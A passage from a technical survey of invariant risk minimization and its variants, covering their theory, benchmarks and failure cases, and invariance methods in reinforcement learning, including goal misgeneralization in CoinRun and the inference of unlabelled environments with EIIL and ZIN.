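For the pooled crate model, the slope is +0.61 in the first warehouse and −0.61 in the second. Predictions about 15 per cent smaller would fit the first warehouse better, and predictions about 5 per cent larger would fit the second better. The slopes cancel in the pooled data, so rescaling the predictions would not lower the loss that ERM minimises, but the squares of the slopes add up to a penalty of 0.75. A model that uses only the push has a slope of zero in both warehouses, but its total loss is 5, compared with 1.43 for the pooled model. The penalty therefore reverses their ranking only if λ is above about 4.8, and the method can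 fail if the user chooses λ badly.

The best-known test uses images of handwritten digits. The model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green. Colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but in only 10 per cent at test time. ERM got 87.4 per cent right in training and 17.1 per cent in the test, while IRM got 70.8 and 66.9 per cent. A model trained on grey images scored 73.0 per cent in the test. IRM came close to that without anyone removing the colour from its images, so it had learned to mostly ignore colour.

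### Invariance as the outcome of a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a game between classifiers, one for each training environment. The model's prediction is the average of the classifiers' predictions. The classifiers take turns changing, each to reduce the loss of the averaged prediction in its own environment. The game reaches a Nash equilibrium when no classifier can reduce the loss in its environment by changing alone.

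When the scratch is the only feature, the game never settles. The average weight that best fits the data is 0.67 in one warehouse and 0.89 in the other, so each turn undoes the previous one and the two classifiers' weights move further apart. When the push is the only feature, the best average weight is 1 in both warehouses, so the game stops there.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. They assume only that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, which is true of linear models and of ReLU networks of arbitrary depth. Under this assumption, changing any one classifier can turn the average into any allowed classifier. At equilibrium, no such change reduces the error in that classifier's own environment, so the average is already optimal in every environment. Unlike IRMv1, the game doesn't need a linear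 classifier. In their experiments, it was about as accurate as the original method or better, and its results varied much less.

### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for the crates and the coloured digits, which each had one spurious feature. More spurious features require more environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor that is invariant across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments is invariant in every environment, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number that the representation keeps. If d is 100 and r is 10, about 100 environments are enough.

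*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper threshold for the number of environments needed in classification. In its model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while d_e spurious features have average values that change with the environment. All the features have Gaussian noise, the inputs are a linear mixture of them, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. Apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, its best solution uses spurious features.

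With too few training environments, IRM can keep a combination of spurious features. Suppose two spurious features average 2 and 1 for a positive label in one environment and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for a negative label. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for a positive label in both environments, so it appears invariant. Using the sum also lowers the training loss, so IRM's objective favors keeping it. In a new environment where the averages are −2 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because it averages 4 there. An image can have hundreds of spurious features, but few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

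### A solution that only looks invariant

A further problem is that neural networks can behave differently in different regions of their input. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor. They draw a ball around each cluster of training data in the space of spurious features. The predictor uses only the stable features inside these balls, but outside them it uses all features, as ERM would.

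Almost all the training data lie inside the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and a ball radius about 22 per cent larger than a data point's typical distance from the centre, less than one point in ten trillion falls outside. The IRM penalty is therefore close to zero, and no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. But if a new environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly all its data fall outside the balls, and the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM would. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed, the predictor can be wrong about 97 per cent of the time.

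The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that the objective doesn't rule it out, but not that training would find it. On the coloured digits, training found a much better one. Still, the theorem means that pressure towards invariance in training, however strong, doesn't by itself guarantee invariance in other environments. The guarantee holds if the training environments cover the range of possible ones, but ERM would then do well too.

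### What the gradient penalty misses

IRMv1 can also fail in a problem with only two yes-or-no features, even with unlimited data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to a label of +1 or −1, a "shape" bit and a "colour" bit. In their example of failure, shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

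| Method | Loss in training | Loss in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, did worse than making no attempt at invariance. It requires only that no single multiplier improve the predictions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the linear version predicts 0.96, while the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When shape indicates +1 and colour −1, it predicts 0.29, while the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors cancel in both environments. The predictions therefore meet the linear requirement, but they are not invariant, because the same prediction of 0.29 corresponds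 to different average labels in the two environments.

Kamath and colleagues show that adding training environments, even infinitely many, may not fix this. They also point out that a truly invariant relation will not look exactly invariant in a finite sample, because the averages will differ by chance. Their two-bit analysis shows that the linear version does find the right predictor in the standard demonstration, the original coloured digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does.

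### When does invariance beat ordinary training?

According to Kamath and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that, on standard image benchmarks, ERM with modern networks and data augmentation matched the best methods designed to generalise to new domains.

Part of the reason may be that those benchmarks involve covariate shift, where the images change between environments but the relation between image and label doesn't. People label photographs by what they see in them, and would mostly give the same image the same label wherever it came from. Under covariate shift, all the features are safe to use, so an invariance method has nothing to remove.

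*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need. Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same solution with similar amounts of data, and neither is clearly better. But if some features are effects of the target, like the scratch, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays wrong however much data it gets. In those cases, IRM comes within a distance proportional to √ε of the right predictor with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance can take 16 times as much data.

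This is the clearest proven advantage for invariance, but the proof covers only targets that are linear or polynomial functions of their causes. The number of environments it requires grows like n^p for n input dimensions and a polynomial of degree p, so 10 inputs and degree 3 require on the order of a thousand environments. The researchers also built versions of the coloured digits with each kind of shift. IRM did much better than ERM when colour was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it, and the two did about equally well under covariate shift.

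An invariance penalty is mainly useful when the features include effects of the target or traces of a hidden common cause. Otherwise, it does little and gives the engineer another setting to tune.

### Repairs from 2025

Two methods from 2025 address the weakness of the penalty. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) use a second network to set the penalty's strength, λ, instead of fixing it by hand. This network is trained to make the penalty as large as possible, while the main network is trained to reduce the total loss. They tested this on seven datasets, with 10 runs per method. One task was to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. The original IRM got 76.3 per cent right on average, and the best new version got 79.5 per cent. Another task was to predict the prices of houses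 built after 1950 from those of older ones, and there the error fell from 0.46 to 0.34. They compared the new method with other methods for generalising to new environments but not with ERM, so it is unclear whether it is worth using instead of ordinary training.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, did include ERM. They prove that a low training loss by itself forces the IRMv1 penalty to be small. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly using spurious features, and the penalty then has nothing left to detect. They borrow an idea from risk extrapolation, a related method, and imagine environments more extreme than those in the data. One version penalises the worst imagined environment. The other penalises differences in the penalty between the real ones. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent:

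| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Repair, worst case | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |
| Repair, differences | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |

On the two artificial datasets, where colour is deliberately misleading, every invariance method beat ERM by more than 30 points, and the repairs changed the result by a few points at most. PACS mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Their environments differ mainly in how the images look, and the invariance methods made almost no difference. ERM scored highest on PACS, even against two newer variants of IRM to which Yoshida and Slavakis had applied their repairs. These results roughly match what the theory of Ahuja and colleagues would predict.

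To make the extrapolation work, Yoshida and Slavakis replace the square of the average slope with the average of the squared slopes for individual examples. But when the target is noisy, this quantity isn't zero even for the right predictor. In the original two warehouses, it adds up to 68 for the push alone and only 28 for the pooled model, so it would wrongly favour the pooled model.

The worst-case version helped in their own synthetic test, which kept the noise in the target constant. It reduced the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22 with two moderately different training environments, but only from 1.42 to 1.01 with two very similar ones. Plain IRMv1 had an error of 0.49 when the environments were very different, so more varied data helped more than the better penalty did.

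## What does invariance achieve in agents that act?

An agent has to act as well as predict, and its actions have consequences many steps later, so a feature unrelated to the next reward may still be essential. An agent also collects its own data, and its policy can create correlations in that data that it then learns as if they were properties of the environment.

### The causes of future reward

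*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses cartpole to show that an agent needs all the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning its causes, their causes, and so on. In cartpole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, so a search for the reward's direct causes would keep those two numbers and drop both velocities. The resulting policy would be poor, because an upright pole that is falling fast needs a different push from one that is standing still.

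They prove that these ancestors are also sufficient, using bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. For a robot that washes dishes, two kitchens with the same dirty plates in the same places are bisimilar, even if their wallpaper differs. Keeping only the ancestors of the reward merges only bisimilar states, so the best policy can still earn the same expected reward.

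The proof applies to a family of environments called a block MDP. Hidden states follow the same dynamics and earn the same rewards in every environment, and only their appearance to the agent differs. Each observation can come from only one hidden state. This definition therefore allows observation shifts but excludes dynamics shifts. A relaxed version lets irrelevant variables, such as the programme on a kitchen television, follow different rules in each environment.

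If the variables are given and the relations are linear, the agent can find the reward's causal ancestors by running invariant causal prediction repeatedly. The first run targets the reward, and later runs target the next value of each variable found so far, until no new variables turn up. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a third variable was a noisy copy of the second and influenced nothing. They trained the models in three environments and then set this variable to new values. The model that used only the selected variables made no generalisation error, while an ordinary regression, which had given the third variable some weight, made very large errors.

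### A shared model and a private one for each environment

Camera images don't come as a list of variables, so Zhang and colleagues also train a neural network to separate what matters from what doesn't. One encoder, shared by all environments, turns the observation into a vector s. Each environment also has a private encoder that turns the observation into a second vector, η. A shared model predicts the next s, a private model predicts the next η, and a decoder combines the two into a prediction of the next observation. The reward model receives only s and the action. The loss for the shared parts is

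error in the next observation + α_R·(error in the reward) − α_C·H(C(s)).

C is a classifier that predicts from s which environment the data came from. H is the entropy of its prediction, which is highest when C assigns every environment the same probability. The encoder is trained to raise this entropy, so any information that identifies the environment has to be encoded in η instead.

This pressure can remove too much. If one training environment is hilly and another is flat, the slope under the robot reveals which environment it is in, so hiding the environment would mean hiding the slope. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, make a similar objection to classifiers of this kind in ordinary prediction. If an outcome is more common in some environments than in others, a representation that looks the same in all of them leads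 to wrong predictions.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on images of a simulated running robot, training on two background colours and testing on others. The method predicted the next observation better than a model trained on the pooled data. They also tried IRM, but its error fell slowly and they found it "very brittle to tune".

Their reinforcement learning test used a version of cartpole in which the agent must first swing the pole up. They appended a copy of the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. The true state had a little noise and the copy had none, so the copy was the better guide in training. The observation also identified the environment, so an ordinary agent could learn to divide the copy by 1 or 2, but it would have no rule for the third environment. Over 10 seeds, the new method had a much smaller gap between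 training and test returns than an agent trained on the pooled data or one that used IRM. But as Kirk and colleagues warned, a gap can also be small because the training return is low. The test also kept the physics the same in all three environments.

### Correlations that the agent creates

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe a problem they call policy confounding, which can arise even within a single environment. An agent that always follows the same routes creates correlations that disappear as soon as it leaves those routes.

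*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) explains this with a corridor of seven positions (numbered 0 to 6) that has a key at the beginning and a door at the end. The agent starts at position 2 and sees its position and whether it has the key. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and each step subtracts 0.01. A trained agent always has the key by the time it nears the door, so there it can ignore whether it has the key and act on its position alone. If a test starts it at position 6 without the key, it heads straight for the door and earns nothing.

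When the trained agent reaches position 6 by itself, moving right earns a reward of 1. If it is placed there, the same move may earn 1 or 0. Policy confounding means that the expected reward differs between these two cases. The correlation between being at position 6 and having the key is strong even before the agent has learned anything. An agent that moved at random had the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits to position 6, and one that chose the best action nine times out of ten had it on 99.9 per cent.

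Suau argues that a common training technique reduces the problem. Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to a score. If the score is the Q-value, moving right at position 6 scores 1 with the key and 0 without it. A score of 0 changes nothing, so the agent gets no direct signal that the second move was a mistake. The advantage function subtracts the average value of the situation as the agent represents it:

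A = Q(s,a) − V(position).

For the random agent, V at position 6 is 0.695. The two scores become 0.305 and −0.695, so each rare mistake counts more than twice as much as each common success. For the agent that is right nine times out of ten, the scores are 0.006 and −0.994. Subtracting V doesn't change the average gradient over unlimited data, but real batches are small and most contain few or no mistakes, so the size of each correction matters.

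In Suau's experiments on three grid tasks, with 10 seeds each, agents trained on advantages coped when the test forced them off their usual routes, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. Rescaling the advantages in each batch, as many implementations do, removed the benefit. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the three tasks. The tasks were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger problems.

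Another remedy is to collect data with several policies and treat each policy as an environment. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this when learning a model of the dynamics. For each state variable, the method looks for the features that predict its next value under every policy. In the corridor, data from a policy that sometimes went to the door without the key would show that position alone doesn't predict the reward. The paper reports more accurate models of a simulated humanoid and faster learning on other control tasks. The method assumes that the physics never changes, so it helps with unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar dynamics.

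### Invariant Policy Optimization

The methods above look for invariant predictions and then build a policy on them. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) instead requires the policy itself to be invariant. It adapts the IRM objective by replacing the loss with the return. The agent looks for a representation Φ of its observations on which a single policy is optimal in every training environment.

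The algorithm, IPO, uses the game devised by Ahuja and colleagues, with policies instead of classifiers. The policies take turns updating, each to raise the averaged policy's return in its own training environment. In the two larger experiments, Φ passed the observations through unchanged, so the policies had to learn which parts of them to ignore.

Sonar and colleagues state that the training environments must differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. A motor whose sign varies between environments breaks this condition, unless the policy has a memory. They compared IPO with ordinary training on pooled data in three experiments:

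| Task and measure | What is new in the test | Ordinary training | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, cost (lower is better) | Distracting inputs | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| Key and door, reward | Colour of the key | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Opening a door, success rate | Friction of the hinge | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In the first experiment, the agent controlled a linear system with 20 state variables. It observed the full state plus 1,000 distractors, which were mixtures of the state variables that differed between environments. The scores in the table come from training in 10 environments. A controller that saw only the true state had a cost of 32.1, and IPO removed about 70 per cent of the ordinary policy's cost above that level. With two training environments, it removed only 29 per cent. Giving the ordinary policy two layers instead of one, which is a simpler change, lowered its cost to 51.4 with 10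 environments. With five environments and only 100 distractors, this two-layer policy had a lower cost than IPO (36.3 versus 42.5).

In the second experiment, a robot on a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was tested with grey ones. The simulator represents red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey is also a larger input than either training colour. IPO and ordinary training both scored 0.94 with the training keys. Their test scores differed by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could be chance. But IPO was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across 10 seeds, compared with 0.12 for ordinary training.

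Only the third experiment involved a dynamics shift. A simulated robot with a hook learned to open doors whose hinge friction was 0 or 0.1, and was then tested on doors with friction between 1.1 and 1.5. IPO was ahead at every level, by 99.0 to 96.6 per cent at 1.1 and by 81.0 to 78.2 per cent at 1.5. But the experiment used only five seeds, and the standard deviations at the highest friction were about 13 points, so the standard error of the difference there is about 8 points, nearly three times the difference.

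In all five runs with IPO, the robot learned to open the door by catching the handle with the inside of its hook. With ordinary training, it used the outside in three runs, the inside in one and both in one. The outside works on a loose hinge but is less reliable on a stiff one, while the inside works on both, so these contexts overlap. It isn't obvious why training at frictions of 0 and 0.1 should lead IPO to the better technique, and five runs are too few to be sure that it reliably does.

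### Making the errors equal

Risk extrapolation, the method introduced by Krueger and colleagues, doesn't look for an invariant representation. It penalises differences in error between the training environments:

minimise Σ R_e + β·Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. If a model's error grows as a correlation weakens from one training environment to the next, it will probably grow further in a more extreme environment. A model with equal errors is less exposed to this, even if its error in the easiest environment has to rise.

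For linear models, Krueger and colleagues prove that exactly equal errors across environments identify the true causes, provided the data include at least three different interventions on every feature and the target is equally noisy in every environment. The two original warehouses violate the noise assumption. Using the push alone to predict a crate's distance gives errors of 1 and 4, while using the scratch length itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both warehouses. A large β therefore leads to a model that relies entirely on the scratch, which is the wrong feature. If the distances were equally noisy in both warehouses and only the reliability of the scratches varied, the same penalty would select the push. Krueger and colleagues also found that the method performed poorly when the noise differed between environments.

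The noise an agent encounters and the mix of states it visits both vary with the environment and with its own policy. IRM copes better with unequal noise, while risk extrapolation copes better with a changing mix of states. Krueger and colleagues tested which mattered more by adding spurious features to the observations in two simulated tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. They chose the settings on a third task, cartpole, and ran each test 10 times. Risk extrapolation did better than both IRM and ordinary training.

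On three standard image collections, by contrast, it scored within one percentage point of ordinary training, much the same result as for IRM.

### Hidden variables and borrowed decisions

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, ask when a policy needs invariance. They study contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some features, takes one action and receives a reward, with no later consequences. They assume that environments can change the features but not how the reward depends on the features and the action.

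Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that invariance matters only when something relevant is unobserved. Suppose a doctor has to choose a dose, and the best dose for a given severity of illness is the same in every hospital. If the doctor can see the severity, ordinary learning is enough. But suppose the doctor sees only a laboratory reading, and one hospital's machine reads two points too high. A reading of 5 then means a severity of 5 in one hospital and 3 in the other, so a rule learned in the first gives the wrong dose in the second. An invariant policy would ignore the reading and use, say, a genetic test whose meaning is the same everywhere. It would lose information that an agent able to work out the machine's error could still use.

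Finding such features in old records is difficult because the doctors who made the records used the reading to choose doses. The reading therefore affected the outcome through the dose, which can make even the right set of features look unstable. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by testing whether invariance would hold under a different policy. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the best invariant policy generalises to new environments. One assumption is that every environment covers the same range of feature values, so the guarantee doesn't apply to values outside that range. They applied the method to doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also starts from contextual bandits and studies the case where domains differ and hidden variables distort the recorded data.

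Sometimes the records contain an expert's actions but no rewards. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, train a policy to copy such an expert in environments the records don't cover. Like Zhang and colleagues, they separate a shared state from private noise and use a classifier to keep environment-specific information out of the shared part. They also minimise the mutual information between the two parts, and penalise actions that would lead to states the expert rarely visited. They describe the method as coping with mismatched dynamics, but it requires the shared state to have the same dynamics in every environment, so only the dynamics of the noise may differ.

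In one test, Bica and colleagues used hospital records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added false clues that matched the doctor's decision with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.8 in the test. Their method predicted 85.5 per cent of the test decisions correctly, compared with 79.4 per cent for the best existing imitation method. Adding the IRM penalty to four existing methods raised the accuracy of one from 78.3 to 79.1 per cent and lowered that of the other three, in one case from 79.4 to 76.6 per cent.

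### When a misleading colour goes with the physics

In most of these tests, the misleading feature was unrelated to the dynamics. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) correlated the two. Its simulated robots came in two body shapes, each with its own dynamics and best policy. In cartpole, one had a narrow cart and a long pole, and the other a wide cart and a short pole. In training, the first shape was blue 95 per cent of the time and the second was green 95 per cent of the time. The test reversed the colours.

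An agent needs to know which body it is controlling, so it has to keep the shape and discard the colour. Dunion and colleagues train the representation so that each number in it gives no extra information about the others once that number's previous value and the agent's last action are known. Colour helps the agent predict the pole's length at first sight, but adds nothing once the agent knows the length from the previous step. Across four tasks, with five seeds each, adding this to an existing algorithm raised its average test return by 77 per cent and its training time by 67 per cent. Both bodies appeared in training, so the test measured whether the agent could still recognise familiar dynamics under a misleading colour.

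da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on three versions of cartpole with different physics and added spurious features. Their method closed 99.8 to 100 per cent of the performance gap. However, it ignores the spurious features by construction, so the result shows how much there is to gain from dropping them, and says little about whether an agent can discover which ones to drop.

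### The coin at the end of the level

The agents of Dunion and colleagues had some evidence that colour and shape were separate, because one training episode in 20 broke the link between them. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun have no comparable evidence about the coin and its position, because the coin is always on the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with new levels. The player starts on the far left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for collecting the coin.

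In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. By contrast, when changed physics causes the failure, the agent typically loses the skill itself.

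The agent's critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the wall at the end was passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

No invariance penalty could have prevented this, because reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same event in every training level. A model that predicts reward from the coin and one that predicts it from the end of the level make identical predictions on the training data, so they have the same loss in every environment, the same IRM penalty and the same variance of errors, however the levels are divided into environments. Invariant causal prediction would select neither feature, because each one passes the invariance test without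 the other. The same problem applies to physics. If every slippery floor in training is dark, an agent can't learn from the data whether darkness or the surface makes a foot slip.

Which feature the agent uses then depends on something other than the data, such as which one its network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour was evidently easier for the network to learn than shape, but the training rewards did not favour colour over shape.

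A little variety in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

A few exceptions aren't always enough, though. In another maze, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they collected more than they could use.

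In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels still failed to learn the intended goal, which was to get the coin. A second agent kept learning on levels where the coin was away from the end, without receiving rewards there, and did learn to go for the coin. Such levels show that there are two possible goals, but without rewards they can't show which one the designer intended, so the learner still needs a built-in assumption to choose between them.

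## Can environments be told apart when nobody has labelled them?

An invariance method compares environments, so it needs a record of which environment each data point came from. Logs often lack this record. For example, a fleet of warehouse robots may store every state, action and next state without noting the floor or the load. An algorithm can propose how to divide the data into environments, but pooled examples alone cannot show whether the division is right. Trajectories contain more information because consecutive steps usually follow the same dynamics.

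### Dividing the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the pooled data and freeze it. This is the reference model.
2. Give each example i a number q_i between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to the first of two environments. Start with random values and adjust them to make the IRM penalty of the reference model as large as possible. Then assign each example to an environment at random, using its q_i.
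3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance method on the two groups.

In the second step, example i has weight q_i in the first environment's loss and 1 − q_i in the second's. Maximising the penalty finds the division in which the reference model looks least invariant.

The coloured digits show why this can work. Colour matches the label in 85 per cent of the pooled training images and shape in only 75 per cent, so the reference model relies on colour. The division that most violates invariance puts the images where colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, while shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both. An invariance method trained on these groups strongly penalises reliance on colour. The contrast was much weaker in the original environments, where colour was right 80 and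 90 per cent of the time.

Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL on two larger datasets. Waterbirds pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and measures accuracy separately for comments that mention different identity groups. For both, the last step used group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst. The table gives test accuracies in per cent:

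| Test | ERM | EIIL | Given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments, average | 92.0 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

The worst group in Waterbirds was waterbirds on land, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images. EIIL put most of these in the same environment as landbirds on water, so it had largely identified the background without background labels. The reference model was trained for one pass through the data. Reference models trained for longer worked less well, perhaps because a network learns the easy background first and the bird later.

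The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than it looks. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by its effect on worst-group accuracy in validation data, and the chosen model made the same prediction for every comment. It was therefore wrong on exactly one of the two classes, so dividing the data by its errors separated toxic comments from the others. The gain came from treating the two classes as groups, not from EIIL discovering identity groups. The tuning also required group labels for the validation data, which many users would not have.

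### When the reference model relies on the right feature

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. To test what happens when it doesn't, Creager and colleagues varied the share of digit labels flipped at random. Flipping more labels makes shape less reliable, while colour still fails to match the label 15 per cent of the time.

With more than 20 per cent of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the given environments. Between 10 and 20 per cent, it fell behind IRM but still beat ERM. Below 10 per cent, EIIL failed, while ERM did well. Shape then predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape, and EIIL splits the digits by whether their shape matches the label. This split makes shape look unstable, so the invariance method discards the feature it should have kept. With a hand-written reference rule that used only colour, EIIL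 worked at every noise level.

Ordinary validation data may not reveal this mistake. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) reran EIIL on Waterbirds and tuned it on held-out data with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set. EIIL correctly classified 68.6 per cent of waterbirds on land, below ERM's 72.8. Training the reference model for 500 steps instead of 100 raised the validation score slightly, from 94.7 to 95.8 per cent, but the test results differed greatly.

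### Two explanations of the same data

A better choice of reference model can't solve the problem in general. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give an example with two features, each of which either matches a yes-or-no label or doesn't. The stable feature is wrong 20 per cent of the time in both environments. The spurious feature is wrong 10 per cent of the time in environment A and 30 per cent in environment B. If the two features make their errors independently and the environments are equally large, the data look like this:

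| Which features match the label | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the stable one | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only the spurious one | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% |

In the pooled column, each feature is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and swapping their names changes nothing. The column would therefore be the same if the roles were reversed, with the second feature wrong 20 per cent of the time in both environments and the first wrong 10 per cent of the time in one and 30 per cent in the other. An algorithm given only pooled data must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them, however much data it has. Environment labels make it possible to tell the features apart, because only one feature's error rate differs between A and B.

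The symmetry makes the example easy to follow, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that any pooled data containing a spurious feature could also have come from a process with different stable features. They tested this by building a second version of the coloured digits. Colour is now the stable feature and matches the label 85 per cent of the time. Shape matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 70 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test. Pooled, the two versions have the same statistics. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

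| Method | Colour is spurious | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4 | 84.7 |

ERM works when the stable feature is stronger than the spurious one. EIIL works in the opposite case, and it succeeded on the original digits because the spurious feature happened to be stronger in that dataset.

### What extra information settles the question

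Lin and colleagues show that a record of when or where each example was collected can replace environment labels. Their method, ZIN, learns a function that divides the data into groups using only this record. It then applies a penalty equal to the amount by which the loss would fall if each group had its own classifier. ZIN adjusts the division to maximize this penalty and the representation to minimize the sum of the loss and the penalty.

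The proof rests on two conditions:

- Once the stable features are known, Z gives no further information about the target.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes that feature's relation to the target.

ZIN can discard a stable feature if the first condition fails, and keep a spurious one if the second fails. The first condition also explains why EIIL is risky. EIIL can give each example any weight, which amounts to letting Z be the example's index. With that much freedom, it can make any imperfect feature look unstable by separating the examples where the feature predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't.

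The experiments illustrate both conditions. When the task was to recognise smiles despite their correlation with gender, ZIN with a single extra attribute as Z got 47.6 per cent right in the hardest test setting, the same as ERM. With seven attributes, such as age and glasses, it got 67.3 per cent, compared with 75.0 for IRM with gender labels. When the task was to identify land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere, ZIN got 66.1 per cent with location as Z and 62.5 with climate, compared with 58.3 for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to the fact that it violates the first condition, because climate itself helps to predict what grows in a place.

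Dynamics shifts can break the first condition too. If a robot's motor weakens over several months, the date helps predict the next state even when the current state and action are known. With the date as Z, ZIN might drop the action from the model, as other invariance methods can when the motor's sign varies.

### What later methods assume instead

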